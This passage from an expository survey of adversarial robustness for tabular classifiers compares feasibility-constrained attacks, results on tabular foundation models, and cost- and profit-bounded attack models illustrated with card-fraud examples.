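With 10 payments averaging 105 euros, the penalty is 100 if the total is 950 and zero if it is 1,050. When a rule determines a feature exactly, the attack can also repair the record by recalculating that feature, here changing 950 to 1,050. Each repair comes after the step that enforces the L2 limit, so it can push the record back over that limit, and the distance needs checking again. If the gradient-based search fails, the attack switches to MoEvA2, the slower genetic algorithm.

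Simonetto and colleagues do not count an altered record as a success if it breaks a rule of the domain. Under this scoring, LowProFool, which minimises a weighted norm, succeeded on only three records across four datasets and five models. The gradient-based part of their new attack succeeded on those three and on more than 6,500 others. A model can therefore seem robust simply because the attack used to test it produces invalid records.

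In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the full attack on two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Developers train this newer kind of model once on artificial tables, and it then classifies new records using labelled examples that the user supplies. The table compares TabPFNv2 and TabICL with XGBoost, which uses decision trees, and two neural networks, TabNet and STG. It shows the percentage of rejected loans, phishing addresses and fatal intensive-care cases that each model classified correctly before and after the attack.

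| Model | Loans, before | Loans, after | Phishing, before | Phishing, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 93.4 | 9.1 | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |

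Doubling the budget ε from 0.5 to 1 barely affected the foundation models, except on the intensive-care data. But running the genetic search for 200 rounds instead of 50 cut their accuracy on the phishing data by more than half.

Simonetto and colleagues found a similar pattern on network records with 360 rules. Changing the permitted distance ε had little effect, but running the search ten times as long cut the accuracy of two neural networks from 94% and 41% to zero. At these budgets, the main obstacle seems to be finding a valid record that fools the model, not staying within ε. The reported accuracy therefore depends heavily on computing time.

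The range of budgets may also partly explain this, because even an ε of 1 is too small to change a category stored in unscaled one-hot columns.

### Cost and gain instead of distance

A feasible change can still be too expensive to make. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose limiting the attacker's cost instead of the distance. They argue that it is unclear whether changing a payment from 200 dollars to 201, or a device from Android to iPhone, is imperceptible. But changing the device certainly costs the attacker something.

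Their cost-bounded attack replaces ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost of turning record x into x′. The cost can be in euros, and it can apply to any type of feature. Unlike a norm, it can also depend on the direction of a change. In the study's model, the total cost is the sum of the costs for the individual features.

Kireev and colleagues also consider what the attacker earns. If a successful attack brings in g(x) and the attacker wants a profit of at least τ, the attack is worthwhile only if

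g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,  or equivalently  c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

Each record therefore has its own budget, and a large payment justifies more effort than a small one. One of the study's datasets contains about 600,000 card payments, in which the attacker can change the e-mail domain, the card type and the device type. The next table uses invented prices for these changes.

| Change | L2, one-hot columns | Cost | Profit on a 60-euro payment | Profit on a 2,000-euro payment |
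|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail domain | 1.41 | 1 euro | 59 euros | 1,999 euros |
| Card type | 1.41 | 20 euros | 40 euros | 1,980 euros |
| Device type | 1.41 | 50 euros | 10 euros | 1,950 euros |
| All three | 2.45 | 71 euros | −11 euros | 1,929 euros |

The first three changes have the same L2 size, though one costs 50 times as much as another. The change to all three features also has the same L2 size for both payments, but a fraudster would make it only for the larger one. Kireev and colleagues found that a defence that treats all records as equally valuable can make a model less robust against attackers who care about profit.

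To find an attack, their method repeatedly makes the change that raises the model's score most per unit of cost. This is too slow for adversarial training, so for that purpose they approximate the cost with a weighted L1 distance. For a categorical feature, the approximate cost is

cheapest change of category × ½ × L1 size of the change in the one-hot columns.

The factor of ½ corrects for the two columns that change. For numeric features, the weights can differ between increases and decreases. L1 can therefore again measure changes to mixed records, but its weights now represent the attacker's expenses instead of the analyst's choice of scaling.

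The study counts any feasible record that achieves the attacker's goal within the budget as a threat, even if the original label is no longer correct. This makes sense for fraud, because a fraudulent payment remains fraudulent whatever device it comes from. It is less convincing for a loan applicant who pays off a debt to win approval, because the lender may be right to approve the new application.

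Cost also doesn't replace rules about relations between features. For simplicity, Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on each other. If they had let an attacker edit the average and the total in the monthly summary separately, a summary in which the two contradict each other would have been feasible for anyone who could pay for both changes.

### Whether the attacker needs to stay unseen

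If a fraudster needs only a valid record that the model accepts, it may not matter how visible the change is. Kireev and colleagues point out that researchers who focus on imperceptible changes exclude attacks that raise a payment from 200 dollars to 2,000 and still evade the detector.

Simonetto and colleagues agree that domain rules are essential but argue that imperceptibility still matters where people review decisions. They cite earlier research on credit scoring with a major bank, where staff who checked applications manually could stop an attack even after the application had passed the model.

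The two positions are compatible, because an attacker can treat the risk of detection as an expense. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain. Suppose a fraudster has a 5% chance of being caught and would then lose 1,000 euros. The expected loss is 50 euros, which turns the 40-euro profit from changing the card type on the 60-euro payment into a 10-euro loss. The same change is still profitable on the 2,000-euro payment.

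The difficulty lies in estimating the 5%, given the lack of experiments with analysts.

### Norms as a research tool

Norms have practical advantages over domain rules and costs. Anyone with the original record, the altered record and the scaling will get the same value for a given norm. A researcher can apply that norm to a new dataset without interviewing fraud analysts or finding out the price of a stolen card. Norms also support mathematical guarantees, such as the certificates for flags and spam accounts discussed earlier.

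A small perturbation can also reveal a fault in a model. If a fraud detector's output changes when a payment rises from 100 euros to 101, the bank has reason to worry even if no fraudster would make that change. To find such faults, the norm only has to describe changes that shouldn't affect the output.

A shared norm also makes models easier to compare. Djilani and colleagues could compare nine models because they used the same L2 budget and the same rules for each. If every team had weighted changes to the features in its own way, a difference in accuracy might have reflected the weighting instead of the models.

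Estimates of the attacker's costs are especially open to dispute. The attacker in the earlier example loses 11 euros by changing all three features on a 60-euro payment. If the price of a device falls from 50 euros to 15, the same attack makes a profit of 24 euros. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that resists a cheap attack also resists the same attack at a higher cost. This is sound, but a very low bound allows almost every change, and defending against so many changes may reduce the model's accuracy on genuine records.

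Costs are also hard to compare across domains. A budget of 50 euros for card fraud has no obvious equivalent for a patient's record. Norms have the same problem to some extent, because an L2 budget of 0.5 leaves an attacker much less freedom in a domain with 360 rules than in one with nine.

Domain rules can also go out of date. Sheatsley and colleagues note that a network service might drop support for a protocol, which would make that once-valid combination impossible. New records can show that an old rule no longer holds, but they can't easily restore a rule that the algorithm deleted because of an older record.

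Learning the rules can also be impractical for large tables. The running time of Valiant's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of features, so Sheatsley and colleagues cut their network data from 41 features to 11, which lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Djilani and colleagues left *CaFA* out of their tests because its rule-learning software couldn't handle the number of constraints in their data.
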